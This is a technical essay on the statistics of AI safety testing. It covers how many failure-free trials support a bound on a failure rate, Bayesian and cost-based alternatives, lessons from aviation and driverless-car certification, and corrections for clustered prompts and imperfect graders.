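A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% is ten times better than the 1% target, but it fails the test about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system needs a true rate of about 0.075%, 13 times lower than the target. This factor is ln 0.05 / ln 0.8 = 13.4 for any small target, so running more trials against a stricter target doesn't reduce it. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate must be 58 times lower than the target.

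The same problem arises under European law on measuring instruments, such as utility meters. Under one of its sampling plans, an inspector tests 50 instruments from a batch and accepts the batch only if none is defective. *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2019) puts the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch with 1% defects, at 39.5%. The rules are meant to keep out batches with 7% defects. Testing 42 instruments would be enough for that, but would still reject 34.4% of batches with 1% defects.

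A high producer's risk also matters for safety. A developer whose good model fails by chance may be tempted to explain the failure away, change the scoring rule or rerun the test until the model passes. Each of these raises the chance of false certification above the stated 5%.

### Plans that allow one or two failures

A test can allow a few failures and keep the same protection against false certification if it has more trials. For a plan that allows up to c failures, the tester adds up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c failures at the target rate. The plan needs enough trials to bring this sum down to 5%. For a target of 1%:

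| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a 0.1% rate passes | True rate with an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 0.075% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 0.17% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 0.24% |

A zero-failure test needs few trials partly because it does not control the producer's risk, which is the chance that an acceptable system fails the test. Allowing one failure takes 58% more trials and cuts that risk from 26% to 8% for a system with a 0.1% failure rate. A developer who expects to be only just below the target needs a much larger test. Giving a system at half the target rate an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,940 trials, and the test must allow up to 12 failures. That is closer to the 3,700 prompts per model that Kaur requires to detect a halving, though here the developer needs to test only one model.

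These calculations assume a particular true failure rate, which the developer doesn't know. Wilson and Farrow choose the sample size by assurance, the chance of passing averaged over the rates the developer considers plausible. Suppose the developer's beliefs about the failure rate p have the probability density 999(1 − p)⁹⁹⁸, which has a mean of 0.1%. The assurance is then 77% for the 299-trial plan and 90% for the 473-trial plan. The tester must fix the number of allowed failures before starting, because adding trials after a failure raises the risk of false certification.

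The same calculation gives an upper bound after any number of failures. If k failures occurred in n trials, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures is 5%. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934, and the zero-failure bound is its simplest case. One failure in 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.91%, and two give 1.21%. A developer with a 1% target can therefore still pass with one failure if the test plan allowed for it.

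Statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The normal-curve formula from A/B testing fails after a clean run because it estimates the standard error from the observed failure rate. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Because failures come in whole numbers, exact bounds usually cover the true rate more than 95% of the time, which makes them wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes this as a trade-off and notes that some regulators require exact intervals.

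Testers have to say whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. The bounds above are one-sided, so they put the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, and its upper end after n clean trials is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n. For 520 clean prompts, the two-sided upper end is 0.71%, compared with 0.57% for the one-sided bound.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact bound to decide whether to accept control software that a buyer can run but not inspect. The software passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below the buyer's target. With the paper's example values of 90% confidence and a 5% target, 45 clean runs are enough. Each run starts from a fresh random state to keep the runs independent. A run counts as a failure if the software breaks a safety limit or doesn't complete its task. Without the second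 condition, software that stopped at once would record no failures.

A trial can also be one answer to one fixed prompt. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the same prompt many times and calculated exact 99% intervals for the chance of a harmful answer. At a temperature of 0.7 they saw no harmful answers, so the lower end of the interval was zero. They saw four when they changed only the temperature, to 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The upper bound from the clean run therefore applies only to that prompt at that temperature.

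### How far a clean result should move belief

An upper bound does not show how strongly a clean result favours one failure rate over another. The likelihood ratio does. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Kaur takes an unsafe system to have failure rate p and an acceptable one to have half that rate, because developers often report a 50% reduction. For n clean trials, the ratio is

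Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way. To update their beliefs, readers multiply their earlier odds that the system is unsafe by Λ. If exactly one of the n trials was a failure, the ratio is 2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹, because a failure is twice as likely on any given trial at the higher rate. For 520 prompts:

| Rates compared | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
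|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Suppose a reader initially thinks a system's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 prompts with no failures, the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.01% and 0.005%, the probability of the higher rate falls only to 49%. A system with a 1% rate would produce 5.2 failures on average in 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. At 0.01% the average is 0.05, so a system with either of the two lower rates would nearly always have a clean result.

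At the top of the one-failure column, a single failure is evidence for the lower rate. Over 520 prompts, a system with a 1% rate averages 5.2 failures and one with a 0.5% rate averages 2.6, so one failure fits the lower rate better. With that many prompts, one failure is evidence for the higher rate only when p is below about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, it is stronger evidence for the higher rate than a clean result is for the lower one. These thresholds are approximately 2 ln 2/n and ln 2/n, so both fall as the number of prompts, n, grows.

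Kaur reports that at a 1% rate, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but at that rate both results favour the lower rate, the clean one more strongly. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

In this comparison, one failure can raise the odds by at most a factor of two, because both systems fail sometimes. One reproducible failure may be enough to settle whether a system can produce a dangerous output at all. Kaur treats this as a separate question and warns against comparing its likelihood ratio with the one for a clean test.

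The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and that the model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable before testing. By Kaur's rule, the developer should release the model only if the test result cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

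These requirements depend heavily on using half the rate as the alternative. A run of 299 clean trials cuts the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 4.5 against 0.5%, 15 against 0.1%, and 20 against a system that never fails. A half-rate comparison suits a developer who claims to have halved the failure rate, but it understates the evidence a clean result gives a developer who needs to know whether a system is dangerous or nearly perfect. A small test provides little evidence about a very rare failure, whichever alternative is used. Even against a system that never fails, 520 clean prompts cut the odds of a 0.01% rate by only 5%.

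### The probability that a passing system is unsafe

The 5% in the clean-trial table is the probability that an unsafe system passes. Readers of a safety report usually want to know the probability that a system that has passed is unsafe. Wilson and Farrow list the two as separate definitions of the consumer's risk.

Suppose every system that takes the 299-trial test has a failure rate of either 1% or 0.1%. The bad systems pass 5% of the time and the good ones 74%. The share of bad systems among those that pass then depends on how many were bad to begin with:

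| Bad systems before the test | Bad systems among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 90% | 38% |

In all three rows, the developer can correctly report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This confidence describes the test, which a system with a rate at or above 1% would rarely pass. The likelihood ratio is also about 1/15 in all three rows. Readers with different starting beliefs can use it to work out how far to shift their odds between the two rates it compares, but not between other rates.

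A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a system is unsafe, but it needs a prior, a distribution of what the analyst believed about the failure rate p before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. After n clean trials, b becomes b + n and a stays the same. If a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible before the test, and afterward p is below about 3/(n + 1) with 95% probability. This is almost the same as the rule of three's bound of 3/n, so people who misread that confidence bound as a probability are in effect using this prior.

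Few people would defend the uniform prior (a = b = 1) for a rare event, because it gives even odds that the failure rate is above 50%. Other priors meant to express ignorance give different limits. After 520 clean trials, the 95% limit is 0.57% with a = b = 1 but about 0.37% with a = b = 0.5, and Winkler and colleagues show that it can come arbitrarily close to zero as a and b shrink. These priors would nearly agree if the data contained many failures, but the choice matters when there are none. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior based on what they know.

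The calculation for the new contrast agent assumes an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three. Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. The same assumption for an AI model would be that it resembles its predecessor, which may be what the test is meant to check.

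They also warn that a pessimistic bound can mislead when used in another calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in a screening programme. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate could be as high as 3/13,000, which puts the chance that the baby really had the disorder below 2%. With 1/14,000, the average of their own distribution, the chance is 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the alarm look less serious. A developer would make the same mistake by using the upper bound on a safety monitor's false-alarm rate to judge its first alarm.

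The developer and the public may also start from different beliefs. Wilson and Farrow let the producer's prior determine the size of the test, since the producer bears the consequences of failing it. They suggest judging the result with a sceptical prior that gives the product only a small chance, such as 5%, of meeting the target. The effect of this depends on how the sceptic's prior spreads probability across the possible failure rates. Suppose a sceptic has a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 5.1, which gives the system a 5% chance of a failure rate below 1%. After 293 clean trials, this sceptic is 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, because most of the rates that seemed likely before the test were far above 1% and would almost certainly have produced failures. Another sceptic starts with a 95% probability that the rate is exactly 1% and a 5% probability that it is 0.1%. After 299 clean trials,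 this sceptic still gives a 56% probability to the 1% rate.

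## Choosing the failure rate a campaign must be able to catch

An online shop picks its minimum detectable effect by asking how small a gain in sales would still be worth having. A safety evaluator can instead ask how many failures after release would be too many. Dividing that number by the estimated number of uses gives the failure rate the campaign must be able to catch.

### From tolerable harm to a target rate

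Let N be the number of exposures in some period, meaning the uses in which the failure could happen. Let h be the average harm from one failure, and H the most harm that is tolerable in the period. A system with failure rate p does N × p × h of harm on average, so the target failure rate is

p = H/(N × h).

When all failures are about equally bad, H/h is the number of failures the developer will tolerate. Suppose a model receives a million requests a month on a dangerous topic, and the developer will tolerate at most ten unsafe answers in that time. The target is 1 in 100,000, and the clean-trial formula gives about 300,000 trials for 95% confidence. The test costs about $15,000 if each trial is a single prompt that costs 5 cents to run and grade, or about $15 million if each trial is an agent run that costs $50.

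A test that finds no failures has to be about as large as the period of use in which the developer would tolerate three failures. Here that is 300,000 requests, or nine days of use. A developer who would tolerate one failure a year needs a test as large as three years of use.

The target is an average, and the monthly count will vary around it. A system that fails exactly once in 100,000 requests on average will produce more than ten failures in about 42% of months. If the developer wants no more than ten failures in 95% of months, the target falls to about 6 in a million and the test needs 486,000 clean trials.

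The harm from one failure may be harder to estimate than the number of uses. Most unsafe answers probably cause no harm, but a few could be disastrous. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US regulator of medical devices combines the chance that a device malfunctions, the chance that this harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives an example tolerance for AI of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the model gets 12 million relevant requests a year and one unsafe answer in 1,000 leads to damage, the target failure rate is about 9 in a million, which takes 340,000 clean trials to test. If one unsafe answer in ten leads to damage, the test needs 34 million. Any error in the estimated share of unsafe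 answers that lead to damage changes the size of the test by the same factor.

*AMJ 25.1309*, an advisory text in the European rules for large aircraft, starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, so a new design should have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), regulators then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic. Dividing the allowance equally gives each condition a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. An AI developer who tests for several kinds of failure also has to divide the allowance. If ten kinds share the ten tolerated failures equally, the target for each is 1 in a million, and the test needs three million clean trials.

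*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these thresholds are proxies for risk and don't express how likely or severe the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 16% for setting a risk tolerance, with partial credit for defining severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition doesn't include a probability, so an evaluator cannot compute a target failure rate from it.

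Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to fix the acceptable failure probability, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone tests the system. They treat this choice as a value judgement that engineers should not make in the course of testing. Fixing the probability first also prevents a developer from looking at the results and then choosing a target that the test happened to meet.

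### Weighing a wrong release against a needless delay

A target rate does not settle how sure the developer has to be that the system meets it. The usual 95% is a convention. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Let O₀ be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. The test multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio Λ. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the new odds are at most 1/L, so the test has to achieve

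Λ ≤ 1/(L × O₀).

With a cost ratio of 100 and even odds, Λ must be 0.01 or less, which is where the earlier figures of 915 clean trials for a failure rate of 1% and 9,204 for 0.1% come from. For the target of 1 in 100,000, if an acceptable model again fails half as often as an unsafe one, the test takes about 921,000 trials, which cost $46,000 at 5 cents each and $46 million at $50 each. For small failure rates the requirement is approximately

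n ≈ 2 ln(L × O₀)/p.

The required number of trials grows with the logarithm of the cost ratio. When the odds are even, raising that ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number of trials by ten. A developer and a critic who disagree widely about the cost of a disaster may therefore still roughly agree on the size of the test.

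Two developers may disagree on how many clean prompts they need if they start with different odds that the model is unsafe. For a failure rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 100, a developer who puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 10% needs 478 clean prompts, while one who puts it at 1% needs two.

Kaur also calculates sample sizes with the cost ratio fixed at 100 as failures get rarer, which makes sense only if the rarer failures are correspondingly worse. If the harm per failure and the amount of use stay the same, a model that fails a tenth as often does a tenth of the harm. The cost ratio then falls from 100 at a failure rate of 1% to 10 at 0.1%, and the required number of trials rises from 915 to 4,602 instead of 9,204. Developers should therefore calculate the cost ratio separately for each kind of failure.

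### What a budget can rule out

Given the largest number of trials the developer can afford, the same formula can be solved for p to find the lowest failure rate for which a clean result can be strong enough. The table assumes a budget of $1 million, and its last column uses the cost ratio of 100, even odds and an acceptable rate that is half of p.

| Cost per trial | Trials | Lowest target at 95% confidence | Lowest target under the cost rule |
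|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 2.2 million |
| $50 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 2,200 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 22 |

Below the limit, a clean result still shifts belief slightly, but by less than the decision requires. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as a practical maximum. If the failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result from that many trials cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe. Kaur argues that people should stop asking for larger test sets for such failures and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not say which dangers fall below the limit, because the true rates for areas such as biological weapons are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

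The limit applies to a particular scoring rule. A stricter grader that also counts borderline answers as failures raises the failure rate, and may make a category testable with a feasible number of trials. Sampling methods that concentrate trials where failures are likely can also reduce the number needed. The limit still holds for a developer who draws trials at random and counts only the final disaster.

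### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers who certify software ran into this limit decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a safety-critical processor for urban trains whose probability of failure had to be below one in a trillion per hour. Aviation's requirement was one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

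Littlewood and Strigini then asked what a failure-free test could show about software like this. For an observer who starts with no particular beliefs about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or about 114,000 years.

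*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli from the same period, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it fails. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also tried predicting reliability from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs. By that method, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the six programs they examined.

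Butler and Finelli found one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system gets one input a day and a test input takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrinks to 1.3 years. They doubted that many real-time systems would benefit, because systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one. A chatbot comes closer to the exception, because a developer can run thousands of prompts in parallel at a few cents each, but long agent runs and expert campaigns do not.

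Human drivers are an obvious benchmark for driverless cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With that benchmark, the clean-trial formula requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that AI developers also compare their models with baselines, but use different ones.

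| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after a clean test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The test in the injury column is much more manageable because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. With 100 cars, an injury-free test would take two months. It would bound the death rate tightly only if the developer knew what share of the cars' injuries would be fatal, which could differ from the share for human drivers.

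Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended RAND's conclusion for cases where accident-free driving is the only evidence. He also identified its main assumption, that the car and how people use it stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly says that a test must use the software version it is meant to support. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a test that takes years would be out of date before it finished.

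Aviation is a weaker precedent for software than Levy and Perl suggest when they cite it as proof that regulators can set numerical limits for very complex systems. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation software standard DO-178, whose drafters declined to set numerical requirements for software errors because they did not trust any available method of estimating them. The standard prescribes a careful development process instead. *Design for Validation* reports that when Britain certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, the regulator's head of avionics admitted that the regulator could not fully verify that software. Aircraft do have a one-in-a-billion failure target, but nobody has confirmed by testing that their software meets it.

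Under British nuclear industry guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini describe, a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however reliable its developers believed it to be. If a plant needed more protection, it had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

An AI developer can similarly test a model separately from the filter that checks its answers. If the model gives an unsafe answer once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one unsafe answer in 100, the combination fails once in 100,000, provided the two fail independently. About 3,000 failure-free trials of the model and 300 of the filter could support those two rates, instead of 300,000 trials of the combination. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because a disguised request that gets an unsafe answer from the model may also get that answer past the filter.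 Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence at extremely low failure rates. Testing the model and filter together avoids the assumption but requires the full 300,000 trials.

### Prior evidence in place of trials

RAND's calculation leaves out evidence from before the test, such as a sound design or a good record in simulation. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a version of it to driverless cars in which the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below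 an engineering goal ε. The method then finds, among all the priors that fit this statement, the one that gives the least favourable result.

After a clean test, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly on the goal and the rest just above the target rate p, where a bad system is hardest to detect. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, this gives approximately

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ]/(p − ε).

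Zhao and colleagues set the goal at one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet it needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The same formula can be applied to the target of 1 in 100,000 unsafe answers, with a goal of 1 in 10 million:

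| Confidence before the test that the model meets the goal | Clean trials needed | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 | $26 million |
| 50% | 297,000 | $15 million |
| 90% | 75,500 | $3.8 million |
| 95% | 0 | $0 |

The last row illustrates the main objection to the method, which is that most of the final confidence can come from the prior. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs no trials. For one who starts at 90%, the trials only raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of about two. The developer also has a financial motive to be optimistic, since starting at 90% confidence instead of 50% saves about $11 million.

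Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and an observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise concludes that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less real-world driving.

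The objection defeats a prior that is only an opinion, but it is weaker against one that rests on evidence other people can check. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems, verified in similar ways, that proved free of safety faults after long use. They also give weight to simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For AI models, the record of similar systems would be short. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, an observer who starts with no view about a development method, and sees it succeed in all n attempts, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten models that all met the goal would justify 92% confidence in the eleventh, if it resembled the others. Developers would also need to know that the first ten met the goal, which takes a great deal of use when failures are very rare.

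The method cannot support a claim better than the engineering goal, however long the test runs without a failure. It is also very sensitive to failures. After one death, an assessor who started 90% confident that the cars met the goal needs 3.9 billion miles to show a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. This is because, after a death, the least favourable prior is one in which cars that meet the goal are almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that these cars do not meet it.

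An analysis that is conservative about one quantity can be overconfident about another. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case prior for an average failure rate can give overconfident answers about whether the rate is below a limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports a similar problem with incomplete records. If a log records that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether it missed a hazard or intervened unnecessarily, even a deliberately conservative analysis can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

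Evidence from an earlier version helps only if the assessor is very sure that the new one is no worse. Zhao and colleagues imagine an old version that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for an assessor who started with 90% confidence in the old version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe, the new version must drive another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because a fairly strong belief that the new version is no worse doesn't make up for lacking that initial 90% confidence in the new version itself.

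## When a thousand trials are worth fewer than a thousand

The clean-trial formula is right only if the trials are independent and the grader makes no mistakes. Trials are often not independent, because many prompts come from a few templates or the test set includes several answers to each prompt. Human and model graders both make mistakes. In either case, 1,000 clean trials may support only the bound that a few hundred would normally give.

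### Prompts from the same template

Suppose a test set has 100 templates, one of which asks for a story where a chemist explains a dangerous recipe. Each template has ten versions that differ only in a detail, such as the chemical. A model that has learned to refuse this kind of story will probably refuse all ten, so the tenth refusal adds little information to the first nine.

The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. It is 0 if trials in the group are independent and 1 if they always end the same way. Suppose a single trial has variance σ² and each template has m trials. The number of failures from one template then has variance mσ² from the separate trials, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of trials. The total is mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect:

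design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information. Kaur calculates that with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for groups of 10 and 3.4 for groups of 25. A thousand trials are then equivalent to about 526 independent trials in groups of 10, or 294 in groups of 25. Even a weak correlation matters in large groups, because the number of correlated pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

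Miller measured how much clustering widens the error bars on three capability tests. MGSM consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Its standard error was 1.88 times what a calculation for independent questions gives, so its 2,500 questions provide about as much precision as 700 independent ones. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. Its ratio was 3.05, so its questions are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10. Testers can't tell from a test's layout how correlated the answers within a group are, so they have to measure it.

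The design effect describes variance, which is a poor guide to the chance of seeing no failures at all. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for rare failures. In this model each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p. The chance that all m trials from one template are clean is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)],

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The table compares the clean trials needed for 95% confidence at a 1% target with ρ = 0.1, rounded up to whole templates. In its last column, about 9% of templates fail 11% of the time and the rest never fail, which gives the same average rate and the same correlation.

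| Trials per template | Design effect | Beta-binomial | A few bad templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 570 | 430 | 470 |
| 25 | 1,025 | 625 | 850 |

Here the design effect gives a higher required number of trials than either model. Clustering raises the requirement under all three methods, but the size of the increase depends on how failures are spread over the templates. A clean run gives no information about that spread, and testers cannot estimate ρ from it because every trial ended the same way. They can take ρ from an earlier test in which a similar model did fail. Without such a test, the cautious choice is to count each template as a single trial, which means 299 templates for a 1% target.

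### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Several answers to the same prompt also form a group. Suppose a tester can collect only 1,000 answers and draws prompts at random from a large pool. The tester can ask 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. In every row of the table, 1% of all answers are unsafe.

| How failures are spread | Chance that 1,000 prompts asked once are all clean | Chance that 100 prompts asked ten times are all clean | Prompts with at least one failure in ten answers |
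|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 0.004% | 0.004% | 9.6% |
| 10% of prompts fail 10% of the time | 0.004% | 0.12% | 6.5% |
| 2% of prompts fail half the time | 0.004% | 13% | 2.0% |
| 1% of prompts always fail | 0.004% | 37% | 1.0% |

With one answer per prompt, each trial has a 1% chance of failure however the failures are spread across prompts, and the trials are independent. A run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The 100 prompts give the same bound if failures are spread evenly, but the bound is 3% if some prompts always fail and the others never do. A tester who does not know how the failures are spread should therefore use more prompts.

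The same conclusion holds for estimating a rate. With T total answers and K per prompt, the variance of the estimate is (K × V₁ + V₂)/T, where V₁ is the variance between prompts and V₂ is the average variance between answers to the same prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses a formula of this form to show that one answer per prompt is best if new prompts are available at no extra cost. Messing (2026) tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same budget on more questions first. Once the questions ran out, rewording the instructions reduced the error further.

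New prompts are not free if an expert has to write them. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

K = √[(cost of a prompt/cost of an answer) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If a prompt costs $5 to write and an answer costs 5 cents to generate and grade, the best number of answers per prompt is 30 when ρ is 0.1 and 10 when ρ is 0.5.

In both designs, the share of unsafe answers estimates the chance that one answer to a random prompt is unsafe, which is the relevant rate for a user who asks once. Asking each prompt ten times also lets us estimate the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer in ten, which is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve. In the table, this share ranges from 1% to 9.6%, although the rate per answer stays the same.

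*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises researchers for comparing these two rates as if they were the same. In one published comparison, one attack in effect succeeded if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the other had only one answer per prompt. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98%. The first attack could therefore look much better even if it were no more likely to succeed on a single try.

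Kaur reports that Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 described 328 harmful prompts, four of which led to an answer that Anthropic judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one bad answer was enough to flag a prompt, the number lies between four and 20, and the rate per answer between 0.24% and 1.2%. Claims about everyday use should use the rate per answer, because answers are what users receive. The card also noted that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of the sampled answers, a far higher failure rate than on the average prompt.

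### Failures that the grader misses

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags. If a system fails in 1% of trials and the grader catches 80% of failures, only 0.8% of trials end in a failure that anyone sees. The number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence becomes

n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − s × p) = 373,

compared with 299 for a perfect grader. A tester who stops at 299 anyway raises the risk of false certification from 5% to 9%.

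Testers need known failures to measure the grader's sensitivity. They can use unsafe answers from an older or weaker model, or write some themselves. Reading a random sample of unflagged trials works poorly when failures are rare, because someone would have to read about 30,000 of them without finding a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged trials are failures.

A sensitivity measured on a few known failures is itself uncertain, and the bound has to allow for this. A simple method divides the 5% allowance for error in two. The tester takes an exact lower limit for s that is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, and then plans enough clean trials to hold the remaining risk to 2.5%. For a 1% target:

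| Known failures caught | Lower limit for sensitivity | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 56% | 653 |
| 80 of 100 | 71% | 520 |
| 20 of 20 | 83% | 442 |

You still need more clean trials with a grader that caught all 20 known failures than with one whose sensitivity is known to be exactly 80%. Labelling another 80 failures may take fewer resources than running another 130 trials, especially if each trial is a long agent run.

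### Flags that turn out to be false

The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of acceptable trials that the grader flags. Suppose f is 0.1%, the true failure rate is 0.01% and the grader catches every failure. In 100,000 trials, the grader flags about 10 failures and 100 acceptable trials, so about 91% of the flags are false. This grader would almost certainly flag even a perfect system at least once in the 29,956 trials for a 0.01% target.

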